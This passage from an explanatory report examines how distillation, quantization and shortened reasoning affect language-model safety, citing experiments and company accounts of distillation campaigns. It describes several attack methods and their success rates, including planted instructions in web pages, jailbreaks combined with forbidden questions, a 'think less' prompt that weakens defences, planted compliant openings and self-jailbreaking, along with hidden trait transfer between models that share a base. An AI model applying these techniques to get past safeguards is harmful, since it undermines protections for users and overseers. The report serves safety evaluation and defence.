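Transfer generally required teacher and student to share a base model. It failed between unrelated models but worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which start from the same weights. A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's extra training has moved its weights by a small amount d. On some prompt the outputs of the two models now differ by Jd, where the matrix J holds the effect of each weight on each output. A student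 that takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes its own weights by ηJᵀJd. Its movement in the teacher's direction is

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the prompt was about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is a different matrix and the product can have either sign. The argument covers only one small step, but training takes many, so experiments are needed to show how far the effect goes.

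Most students that companies train to save money don't share a base with their teacher, so they can't inherit anything through this hidden route. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama share no base, and neither do R1 and its students, so the R1 students' weakness on discrimination more likely came from the visible content of the samples. Hidden inheritance could happen when a developer prunes a model and then trains the result with the original as its teacher, because the pruned model keeps many of the original's weights. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, so the Llama pair in the template experiment shares a base in this sense.

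### A student without its teacher's censorship

Chinese models often decline or deflect questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and a buyer may worry that a student distilled from one will do the same. CTGT reported in July 2026 that a student of DeepSeek V4 Flash had not inherited the teacher's censorship. CTGT sells distilled models, so this result should count as a vendor's claim until an independent group repeats the test.

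The claim is plausible, though, because censorship of this kind appears only when someone asks about particular subjects. A training set of mathematics, code and business documents contains no examples of it. Hidden transfer is also unlikely if the student comes from a different model family than the teacher. By the same reasoning, the student may not inherit the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests, which a buyer would rather keep.

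### What would reconcile the results

Most of these findings fit a simple account. A student learns what the samples show and loses some of what it had learned before if the samples don't use it. It picks up traits that aren't visible in the samples only when the teacher is a closely related model.

| Experiment | What the samples showed | Shared base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues, chat format | Helpful answers only | Only in the Llama pair | Students lost refusals |
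| Zhang and colleagues, all replies | Refusals and careful answers | No | Two of three students less safe |
| Zhang and colleagues, simple refusals | Refusals only | No | Two of three students safer |
| Pan and colleagues | Correct decisions, briefly explained | No | Skill gained, some caution lost |
| Cloud and colleagues, same base | Numbers | Yes | Trait transferred |
| Cloud and colleagues, unrelated models | Numbers | No | Trait did not transfer |

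Gemma-2-2B was an exception, becoming less safe even after training on nothing but simple refusals. It was the safest student before training and so had the most room to get worse, but Qwen3-8B started at nearly the same level and improved. Gemma-2-2B was also much smaller than the other two students, but size may not be the reason, since a later Gemma model with 12 billion weights got 6.8 points worse when trained on all the replies.

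A single experiment could test this account directly. Researchers would start with a teacher that has one easily measured habit, such as declining questions about a harmless subject. They would train students from the teacher's base model and from a different one, using samples that include the subject for some students of each base and samples that omit it for the others. If the account is right, every student should acquire the habit except those that have a different base and saw no samples about the subject. The published studies vary one of these conditions at a time and measure different traits, so the results in the table come from experiments that are not directly comparable.

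### Distillation without permission

Developers commonly distil their own models to sell cheaper versions. American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission, using large numbers of disguised accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, attributes more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to the Chinese company MiniMax and says they targeted coding and the use of software tools. In October Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to copy Claude's abilities while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

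OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts in July to obtain the hidden reasoning of its models and places people associated with Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, at the core of the campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempts involved about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI did not claim they had all succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

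Both companies argue that such copying is dangerous as well as unfair. Anthropic wrote in February that copied models probably would not keep the original's safeguards. Its October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), argues that rivals can copy advanced abilities without building equally strong safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, warns that a copy could help with cyberattacks that the original would have refused to assist. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which OpenAI has reported its findings, is more cautious. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns only that copying capabilities without the corresponding safety measures may lead to misuse.

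Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as the company's classifiers that block dangerous requests and its staff who close suspicious accounts. Training on Claude's replies cannot copy these, so no experiment is needed to show that they are lost, although the rival may build its own. A student can learn refusals, however, because they are part of the model's replies.

The controlled experiments give the companies' warning some support on refusals. Samples gathered to copy coding skill probably contain few refusals, and training on them can weaken any tendency to refuse that the student already has. But a rival can add safety training before releasing the student, and the China Unicom team's repair of the R1 students took only about 50,000 samples. A copy's safety depends on what its developer did after distillation, which can't be inferred from the number of harvested exchanges.

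### OpenAI's study of cyber skill

In an internal study described in its November post, OpenAI measured how much more capability a student gains when it sees its teacher's full reasoning. Every student started from the same pretrained model and learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version of the training data contained what a user normally sees: final answers, the teacher's tool use, and summaries of its reasoning. The other version contained the exact reasoning.

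After this fine-tuning, students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. The company then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning was then ahead only at the largest amount of computing tested, and that the student trained on summaries did better with less computing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted at higher computing budgets.

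OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous skill. The result after further training only weakly supports this, since a serious rival would presumably do that training too. A rival with plenty of computing power might still benefit from the full reasoning, and attackers may well pay for the largest budget when one success is worth a lot. For anyone running the student on a small budget, the summaries that every customer can see would have been better training data.

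The comparison also can't show the total skill that distillation transfers, because both students learned from the same teacher. It measured the students' skill but not their willingness to help an attacker.

The companies have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Distillation lets competitors reproduce their models' abilities faster and at lower cost, and the cheaper copies take their customers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict AI models. Anthropic says its new defences cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that this claim rests on internal evaluations. Anthropic also says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight the campaigns. The lost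 revenue is evidence that it is committed to stopping distillation, but a company would accept that loss to protect its market as readily as to prevent misuse.

Outsiders could check part of the safety claim by sending the same harmful requests to Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the American models they allegedly copy, then comparing how often each model refuses. To find out whether distillation caused any difference, the testers would also need to know what each company trained on, and Moonshot denies that distillation took place.

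## Shorter reasoning and safety

Quantization, pruning and distillation change a model's weights. Developers and customers can also save money by having the model reason less before it answers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a reply with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer costs 5.3 cents, excluding the prompt. With 500 tokens of reasoning it costs 0.8 cents, so a million replies cost $8,000 instead of $53,000.

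### Five ways to shorten reasoning

The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is an effort setting. The test prompts that Li and colleagues published for their Huawei study include several kinds of setting. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, a line in the prompt sets the reasoning to "low" or "high". ByteDance's Seed-OSS receives a token budget and reports how much remains after every 1,024 tokens. Qwen3 skips its reasoning when the prompt contains a "no think" command.

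Software outside the model enforces a token cap. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the software counts reasoning tokens and, at the limit, inserts an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:". If the model stops too early, the software inserts "Wait," and the model continues.

Developers can also train for brevity with reinforcement learning that penalises length. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes the penalty behind the model Kimi 1.5. The model answers a question several times. If its answers run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct answer below the midpoint of 3,000 gets a bonus and a longer one loses reward. A wrong answer never gets the bonus. *Stop Overthinking* (2025) describes the L1 models, which instead learn to meet a target length stated in the prompt. *Fast on the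 Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses when the penalty is so strong that answers become shorter than the model needs. These rewards measure length and correctness, so they don't protect refusals, and neither does a quantizer's reconstruction error.

A fourth method fine-tunes the model on shortened reasoning, such as solutions with unneeded tokens deleted. A fifth, routing, sends easy prompts to a fast mode that answers immediately. A separate program can choose the mode, or the model can learn to choose it.

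### The case for letting a model reason

Ordinary chat models largely decide whether to refuse within the first few tokens of the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that a reasoning model can decide this at any point in its reasoning. Developers can make use of this with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to apply its safety rules in its reasoning before it answers.

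In one example, Li and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B for a fake review that would damage a business, and started the model's reasoning with a planted promise to write one. The model then cited its policy against defamation and refused. A model that had to answer immediately would have had no chance to correct course before answering.

Reasoning can improve safety only if the model has rules to consult. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) list four conditions for a safe response: the model must be able to separate instructions from other text, someone must have written safety rules, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They expect longer reasoning to help only with the fourth condition.

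### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini and attacked the models at each level. They did no extra training against the attacks.

Many of the tasks had an exact rule. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or add 1 to the result. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. As reasoning increased, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero. A few attacks became more successful at first, apparently because a model with very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's instructions either.

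The team also combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions. The models' score on their worst tenth of replies rose almost steadily with more reasoning. Then 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing its effort level. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels and tried each prompt at the other four.

| Effort level | Average attempts per success | Prompts from other levels that worked, out of 80 |
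|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 29 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 24 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 17 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 16 |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 15 |

The top three effort levels differ by only two prompts in the last column. A customer who lowered the effort from the top level to the middle one would have lost little protection against reused attacks, but new attacks would have needed fewer attempts to succeed.

More reasoning did not help against an attacker program that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. More reasoning also did not clearly help when Zaremba and colleagues put harmful questions into the past tense and added many examples of compliance, an attack that succeeded up to 25% of the time. They attribute both results to ambiguity. A rewrite usually removes the harmful intent, and a general answer about how people once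 plagiarised may not break any rule. If so, there was nothing for the model to catch by reasoning longer. But this also means that the evidence for reasoning is strongest on tasks with artificial rules and weakest on the harmful requests that most refusal tests use.

Two other findings matter for systems that choose their own reasoning length. The team found that a "think less" prompt made the models shorten their reasoning, and other manipulation then worked more often, especially on o1-mini. A router that sends easy-looking prompts to a fast mode could be vulnerable to the same attack, although operators can watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. In some of those cases the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop, so unusually long reasoning on a single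 prompt is not a sign of safety.

### Replies from tests on open models

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, capping their reasoning at between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%, and avoided revealing secrets in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. More reasoning made almost no difference on plain harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every cap.

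The difference probably lies in the prompts. In the tests with planted instructions, the prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the data block, and a model with more tokens had more chance to notice and apply that rule. The prompts with harmful requests contained no such rule. These results suggest that a short reasoning cap is much riskier for an agent that reads web pages and e-mails than for a chatbot that answers plain questions.

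Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning text by itself, since users of open models can read it. By this measure longer reasoning was worse. For the R1 student with 14 billion weights, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed clear of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple bound. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance that L tokens contain a harmful one is at least

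1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It assumes that the risk never falls below p, which may not hold once the model's reasoning has settled on a refusal. The team acknowledges that harmful text in the reasoning matters less for some attacks than for others. An attacker can take a secret key directly from the reasoning, but an attack meant to make an agent send an e-mail succeeds only if the agent sends it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it reasons.

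Other researchers found that reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on harmless mathematics or code, generated reasons to comply with such requests and then complied. In a pilot for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), a model with 32 billion weights complied with 27 of 100 harmful requests when its reasoning was kept to a minimum, 51 when it reasoned at its natural length, and 80 when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

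Safety training may explain why the results differ. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a small classifier to measure how strongly a model's internal state signaled refusal. This signal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned reasoning models, but little or not at all in well-aligned ones. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, a short reasoning budget would reduce safety most in a well-trained model, while a model with little safety training might lose nothing or even become safer.

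### Fast and slow modes of the same model

Hybrid models can answer with or without reasoning, and they allow a direct comparison because both modes use the same weights. Li and colleagues tested ten of them in their study of 32 models. The table shows, for four of the ten, the percentage of replies on SORRY-Bench that the team's classifier flagged as unsafe. The team added no manipulation of its own here, but the 9,236 prompts already include 20 jailbreak styles.

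| Model | Slow, reasoning and answer | Slow, answer only | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.9 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.3 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Average | 16.3 | 10.8 | 9.3 |

On average, slow mode looks 7 points worse on safety, but counting only the answers shrinks the gap to 1.5 points. Most of the gap comes from the reasoning text, where a model may describe a harmful act before it declines to help. The answers matter most for a service that hides the reasoning.

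The average gap is small, but the effect differed between models. GLM-4.5-Air was safer in slow mode. The three Qwen models' answers averaged 11.3% in slow mode and 7.4% in fast mode, so for them reasoning also made the final answers less safe.

Li and colleagues use a majority vote, so the classifier's tendency to over-flag reasoning affects these results only where it makes the same mistake most of the time. In one of their examples, it made the mistake about 10% of the time, and the vote would almost always correct an error that rare.

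Under the strongest manipulation, which planted an encouraging opening in the model's own reply, slow mode was safer by an average of 5.8 points across all the models tested. GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe replies to 35.2% of AdvBench prompts in fast mode and to none in slow mode. However, the attack differed somewhat between the two modes. In slow mode the opening went into the reasoning, so the model had time to recover before answering, while in fast mode it became the start of the answer. This chance to recover is a real benefit of reasoning only if an attacker who can plant the opening cannot also switch the reasoning off.

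### Models trained to be brief

Few experiments train a model for brevity and then test its safety. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) notes that work on efficient reasoning often overlooks trustworthiness. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, comparing models trained to reason more briefly with their originals. The table shows its results for Qwen3-8B. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes as an agent, so a lower AgentHarm score is safer.

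| Version | Safe replies, HarmBench | Completion, AgentHarm | Average reasoning tokens, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 682 |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 553 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0% | 61.3% | 505 |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 648 |

The two L1 versions lost about 10 points on safety, roughly three standard errors if the replies are independent. The smaller losses could be due to chance. Length does not explain the pattern. TokenSkip, which drops tokens from the reasoning, shortened it as much as L1 did but lost only 3.5 points. Telling the model to be concise made it write more on these prompts, yet its safety score still fell.

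The content of the training is a better explanation. L1's developers trained it on mathematics and science, and training on other harmless material has weakened refusals in models that were never asked to be brief. Zeng and colleagues suggest this cause, and also that shorter reasoning leaves less room to consider harm, but they tested neither. L1 training barely changed the safety of two smaller models, which had given safe replies to only 21.5% and 30.5% of the requests beforehand, so their rates had less room to fall.

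The preference training used pairs of replies in which the better one was also shorter. On a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from R1, this raised the share of safe replies from 71.5% to 82.2% and cut the reasoning on HarmBench from 1,378 tokens to 376. A model can therefore become safer while its reasoning gets shorter, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the chosen examples.

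Zeng and colleagues also propose an efficiency score:

E = (score / original score)² × (original length / length)^½

where a value above 1 counts as a net benefit. A shortened version of QwQ-32B-Preview gave safe replies to 54.2% of harmful requests, down from 64.2%, while its reasoning fell from 1,718 tokens to 847. Its score is 0.71 × 1.42, or about 1.02. A 10-point loss of safety thus counts as slightly better than no change, so a buyer should look at the safety results separately.

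In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained L1 models with a reward for meeting a length target and giving replies that a safety classifier accepted. On 60 jailbreak prompts, the trained models were safer at longer targets. At the shortest target, 512 tokens, quantizing to 4 bits cut the number of safe replies from 24 (40%) to 6 (10%). The 8-bit copies gave two to four fewer safe replies (3 to 7 percentage points).

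Balaji and colleagues suggest using the time saved by quantization for longer reasoning. In their example, an 8-bit model with 1.5 billion weights reasoned for 2,048 tokens and came within 1.4 points of the 16-bit model's safety score at 1,024 tokens. But it took 19 seconds instead of 15, so the extra reasoning took more time than quantization saved.

Neither experiment measured over-refusal, so the brief models may simply have become more willing to help in general.

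### Reasoning length and confidence

Neither team measured calibration, but Zeng and colleagues tested whether models recognise questions that the supplied text can't answer. The Qwen3-8B versions scored within about 3 points of the original. After L1 training, a model with 1.5 billion weights recognised about 35% of unanswerable questions, down from 51.0%. A small model trained for brevity may therefore be much more likely to invent an answer.

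Studies that vary reasoning length without training for brevity have found conflicting effects on calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as models reasoned longer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when they judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Letting the models search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. The extra reasoning may have helped so little on this task because it can't supply facts that a model lacks.

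*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every effort level. From low to high effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so the models became surer of their wrong answers. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found no simple relationship between reasoning length and error, only a modest rise in error for small models beyond 10,000 tokens. Cutting reasoning from 5,000 tokens to 500 could therefore make a model's confidence more or less reliable, depending on the model and the questions.

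Shorter reasoning also gives a person fewer steps to check. But even a long reasoning trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, according to research cited in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026).

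## Cheap models that kept their safety training

Some inexpensive models do very well on safety tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with more than 90% of their weights stored at about four bits each. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, yet Li and colleagues at Huawei ranked it the safest of the 32 open models they tested.

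### Safety training at four bits

Both models are mixtures of experts, meaning each layer holds many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for any one token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model has 20.9 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion per token, and the larger has 116.8 billion and uses 5.1 billion. OpenAI stores the experts' weights in MXFP4 at 4.25 bits per weight, so the larger model takes up about 65 GB and fits on one 80 GB chip. At 16 bits it would need about 234 GB, or three such chips.

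The design saves money even without the 4-bit format. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compared the smaller model, run at 16 bits on a single chip, with two conventional models of 32 and 34 billion weights. The smaller model generated tokens faster and used less energy and memory, but it took longer to produce its first token.

OpenAI used MXFP4 during post-training, when developers normally teach a model to refuse. Training of this kind usually keeps a precise copy of each weight but computes the model's replies with rounded values. In the earlier example, rounding erased a safety adjustment from 0.28 to 0.30 because both values became 0.27. During training with rounded values, that adjustment would not change the replies, so training continues until the weight passes 0.308 and rounds to 0.347, or until changes in other weights produce the refusal.

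OpenAI also ran all its evaluations on the MXFP4 weights, according to *gpt oss*, its guide to the models' code. The safety scores therefore apply to the weights people download, at least until someone converts them to another format.

Training at low precision helps protect refusals only if the training data also teach the model what to refuse. In *Q-resafe*, Kejia Chen and colleagues applied a quantization-aware method called LLM-QAT to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmless conversations as training data. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits and to 15.1% at 8 bits. Since the two precisions gave similar results, the extra training probably caused most of the increase.

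Developers could save more by also pretraining in MXFP4. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) trained a model of the gpt-oss-20b design this way and reached a prediction loss of 3.335, compared with 3.328 at 16 bits. The gap was twice as large without a correction for weights that flip back and forth between two neighbouring values. Training took 5% more steps than at 16 bits to reach a set quality target. These figures measure only how well the model predicts text. In Kaya's experiment, a loss of just 0.005 accompanied a 5.8-point change in compliance with jailbreak prompts.

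### What Huawei's ranking can show

Li and colleagues ranked the models by how often they gave unsafe replies to five collections of harmful requests. They tried several manipulations on each collection and used the result of the most successful one. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking came second and gpt-oss-120b third. The method put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the team attacked hybrid models in both fast and slow modes and counted the worse result. Only unsafe replies affected the ranking, so a model that refused everything would have come first.

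The ranking shows that a model can store most of its weights at about four bits and still be very hard to manipulate. It doesn't show what effect the low precision had, because OpenAI's models also differ from the others in training data, safety training and design. Li and colleagues interpret the gaps between model families as a sign of how much each developer invests in safety.

Other results from the study support that interpretation. The instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-Next share a base model, but their safety differs widely because Alibaba trained them differently afterwards. Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than a year older. Gemma-3-27B, a conventional model without separate experts or a reasoning mode, was among the five safest. The effects of these training differences are large enough to hide a modest effect of rounding.

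OpenAI would have to post-train a 16-bit version of gpt-oss on the same data and compare the two models to isolate the effect of precision. Kaya's tests can't replace that comparison because they used models that were converted to MXFP4 only after they had finished training at higher precision.

Li and colleagues also found no general relationship between a model's size and its safety, and in most families the larger models were easier to attack. A buyer who chooses a smaller model doesn't necessarily get a less safe one.

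### Large and small models from the same developer

Comparing two models from the same developer removes some of the difference in safety investment. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists scores for both gpt-oss models on requests that OpenAI's policies forbid. The table converts these scores into the percentage of requests each model complied with.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
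| Personal data, semi-restrictive | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0 | 2.9 |
| Personal data, restricted | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0 | 2.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 0 | 1.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Violent crime | 0 | 0 |

Both models did well, but the smaller one did worse in six of the eight categories and no better in the other two. Averaged over the categories, the smaller model failed on 2.0% of requests and the larger on 0.6%. That is a small difference for a model that needs about a fifth of the memory, although a threefold rise in failures would be noticeable in a service with millions of users.

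Huawei ranked the two models in the opposite order. The most likely reason is that its ranking depends on the most successful manipulation, while OpenAI's categories seem to measure whether models refuse ordinary forbidden requests. A small model can be slightly better at resisting an attack even if it is slightly worse at recognising such requests.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models. They sent harmful requests first without manipulation and then with an encouraging opening planted in the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies.

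| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, planted opening | XSTest, plain | XSTest, planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5 | 75.8 | 1.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8 | 83.9 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Google's cheaper Flash model was as safe as Pro on plain requests. With the planted opening, Flash gave unsafe replies to about 42 more of AdvBench's 520 requests than Pro did, a difference too large to be due to chance. Still, the attack raised the rate of unsafe replies by more than 70 percentage points in both models, so paying for Pro would have added little protection. OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini resisted the same attack almost completely.

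The choice of interface also affected the results. The planted opening succeeded on 93.5% of AdvBench requests when Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2's text-completion interface, but on 59.6% through its chat interface. A provider can therefore reduce this risk without changing the model or its price.

These comparisons cover refusal but not over-refusal or hallucination (inventing false facts). Hallucination may be more common in small models because they store less factual knowledge. A buyer would also want to know whether the developer distilled the small model from the large one, but can't tell from test scores.

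### Q-resafe

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't repeat the developer's safety training. Researchers have proposed repairs that take fewer resources and use the original model as a guide. *Q-resafe*, for example, trains a patch for a quantized model.

Chen and colleagues send each training prompt to both the original and the quantized model. They treat the original's reply as the better one, so nobody has to label the data. The patch then minimises a standard loss for learning from preferences, called direct preference optimization:

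L = −log σ( β · log[p(better) / p₀(better)] − β · log[p(worse) / p₀(worse)] )

p is the probability the patched model gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability before the patch, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss reacts. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising the log-probability of the better reply by 5 and lowering that of the worse reply by 5 cuts the loss to 0.31.

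To decide which weights to change, the method gives each weight w the score

|w · ∂ℓ/∂w|

where ℓ is the model's loss on a reply. The score estimates how much ℓ would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.10, whereas a weight of 2.0 with a slope of 0.01 scores only 0.02. The method patches the highest-scoring weights, rounds the patch to the model's low-precision format, and repeats the selection as training proceeds.

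Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that the patch could change in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench scores conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Weights patched | Attack success rate | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | none | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair works on this test, but the table doesn't support the reason given for patching only selected weights. Chen and colleagues argue that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that leaving the others alone preserves the model's usefulness. Yet their default setting patches 60% of the weights, and conversation quality was best when they patched all of them. Selection does save computing time, since ordinary preference training without it made the model just as safe but took 3.8 to 9.6 GPU-hours.

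For models quantized with AWQ, the team used a version of the repair that needs no training. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds only the others to 4. In one setting of a test that varied the sampling settings to draw out harmful replies, attacks succeeded on 25.1% of requests against the original model, 42.4% against the AWQ copy and 25.0% against the repaired copy. If the repair kept the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, the repaired copy would have averaged 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, losing most of the saving from 4-bit storage.

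In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) proposes a related repair that moves a quantized model's weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour. Le also considers keeping some neurons at higher precision.

### The contrastive alignment loss

Wee and colleagues change the quantizer's objective so that the quantized model needs no patch afterward. Their method builds on quantizers that transform the weights before rounding them. A layer's output WX equals (WT)(T⁻¹X) for any invertible matrix T, so the quantizer can search for a T that makes the numbers easier to round. It then merges T into the weights, so the model runs no slower.

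Instead of choosing T only to keep errors small, Wee and colleagues minimise

L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

where p_Q, p_FT and p_PT are the next-token probabilities of the quantized, fine-tuned and pretrained models. The first term pulls the copy towards the fine-tuned model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. The pull uses only the 500 tokens that the fine-tuned model considers most likely. The push uses the 500 tokens on which the fine-tuned and pretrained models differ most. The team set α to 0.75.

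Suppose that only two tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant reply. The fine-tuned model gives the refusal 90% and the pretrained model gives it 20%. The loss for three possible copies is:

| Copy's probability of refusing | Pull term | Push term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.037 | 0.832 | −0.587 |
| 90%, same as the fine-tuned model | 0 | 1.363 | −1.022 |
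| 97% | 0.053 | 2.311 | −1.680 |

The third copy has the lowest loss, although it refuses more readily than the model it is meant to reproduce. Wee and colleagues state that, with α = 1 and all tokens included, the loss is lowest when the copy exactly matches the fine-tuned model. The example contradicts this, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of refusal approaches 100%. In practice, T cannot change the model arbitrarily, which limits the overshoot. But when the team set α to 1 and used every token, perplexity rose from about 8 to 69,031.

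On the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, the safety gain over the best existing quantizer was 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.8 for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. When the team compared settings for Llama-3.1-8B on the same test, scores moved up and down by a point or more between neighbouring settings, so part of the 2.6-point gain may come from picking the best of several noisy results.

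Wee and colleagues calibrated their method on encyclopaedia text. On such text, the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model probably reflects chat training in general more than refusal, so it is unclear how much the method preserves refusal itself. Preserving general chat behaviour may still help safety, and the method did better than three other objectives that the team tried in the same software.

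### Q-realign

A company that fine-tunes a chat model for its own task might weaken the model's refusals without meaning to, especially if some harmful examples slip into the training data. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization, which the company will probably do anyway, to restore those refusals.

They first record the internal activity of the chat model, as it was before the company's fine-tuning, on 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. For each layer they fit a simple classifier, w·h + b, where h is the layer's average activity on a prompt. A positive value means the prompt looks harmful. The classifiers are more than 90% accurate in every layer.

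When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scaling and clipping of each layer to minimise

(1 − y) · ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y · λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

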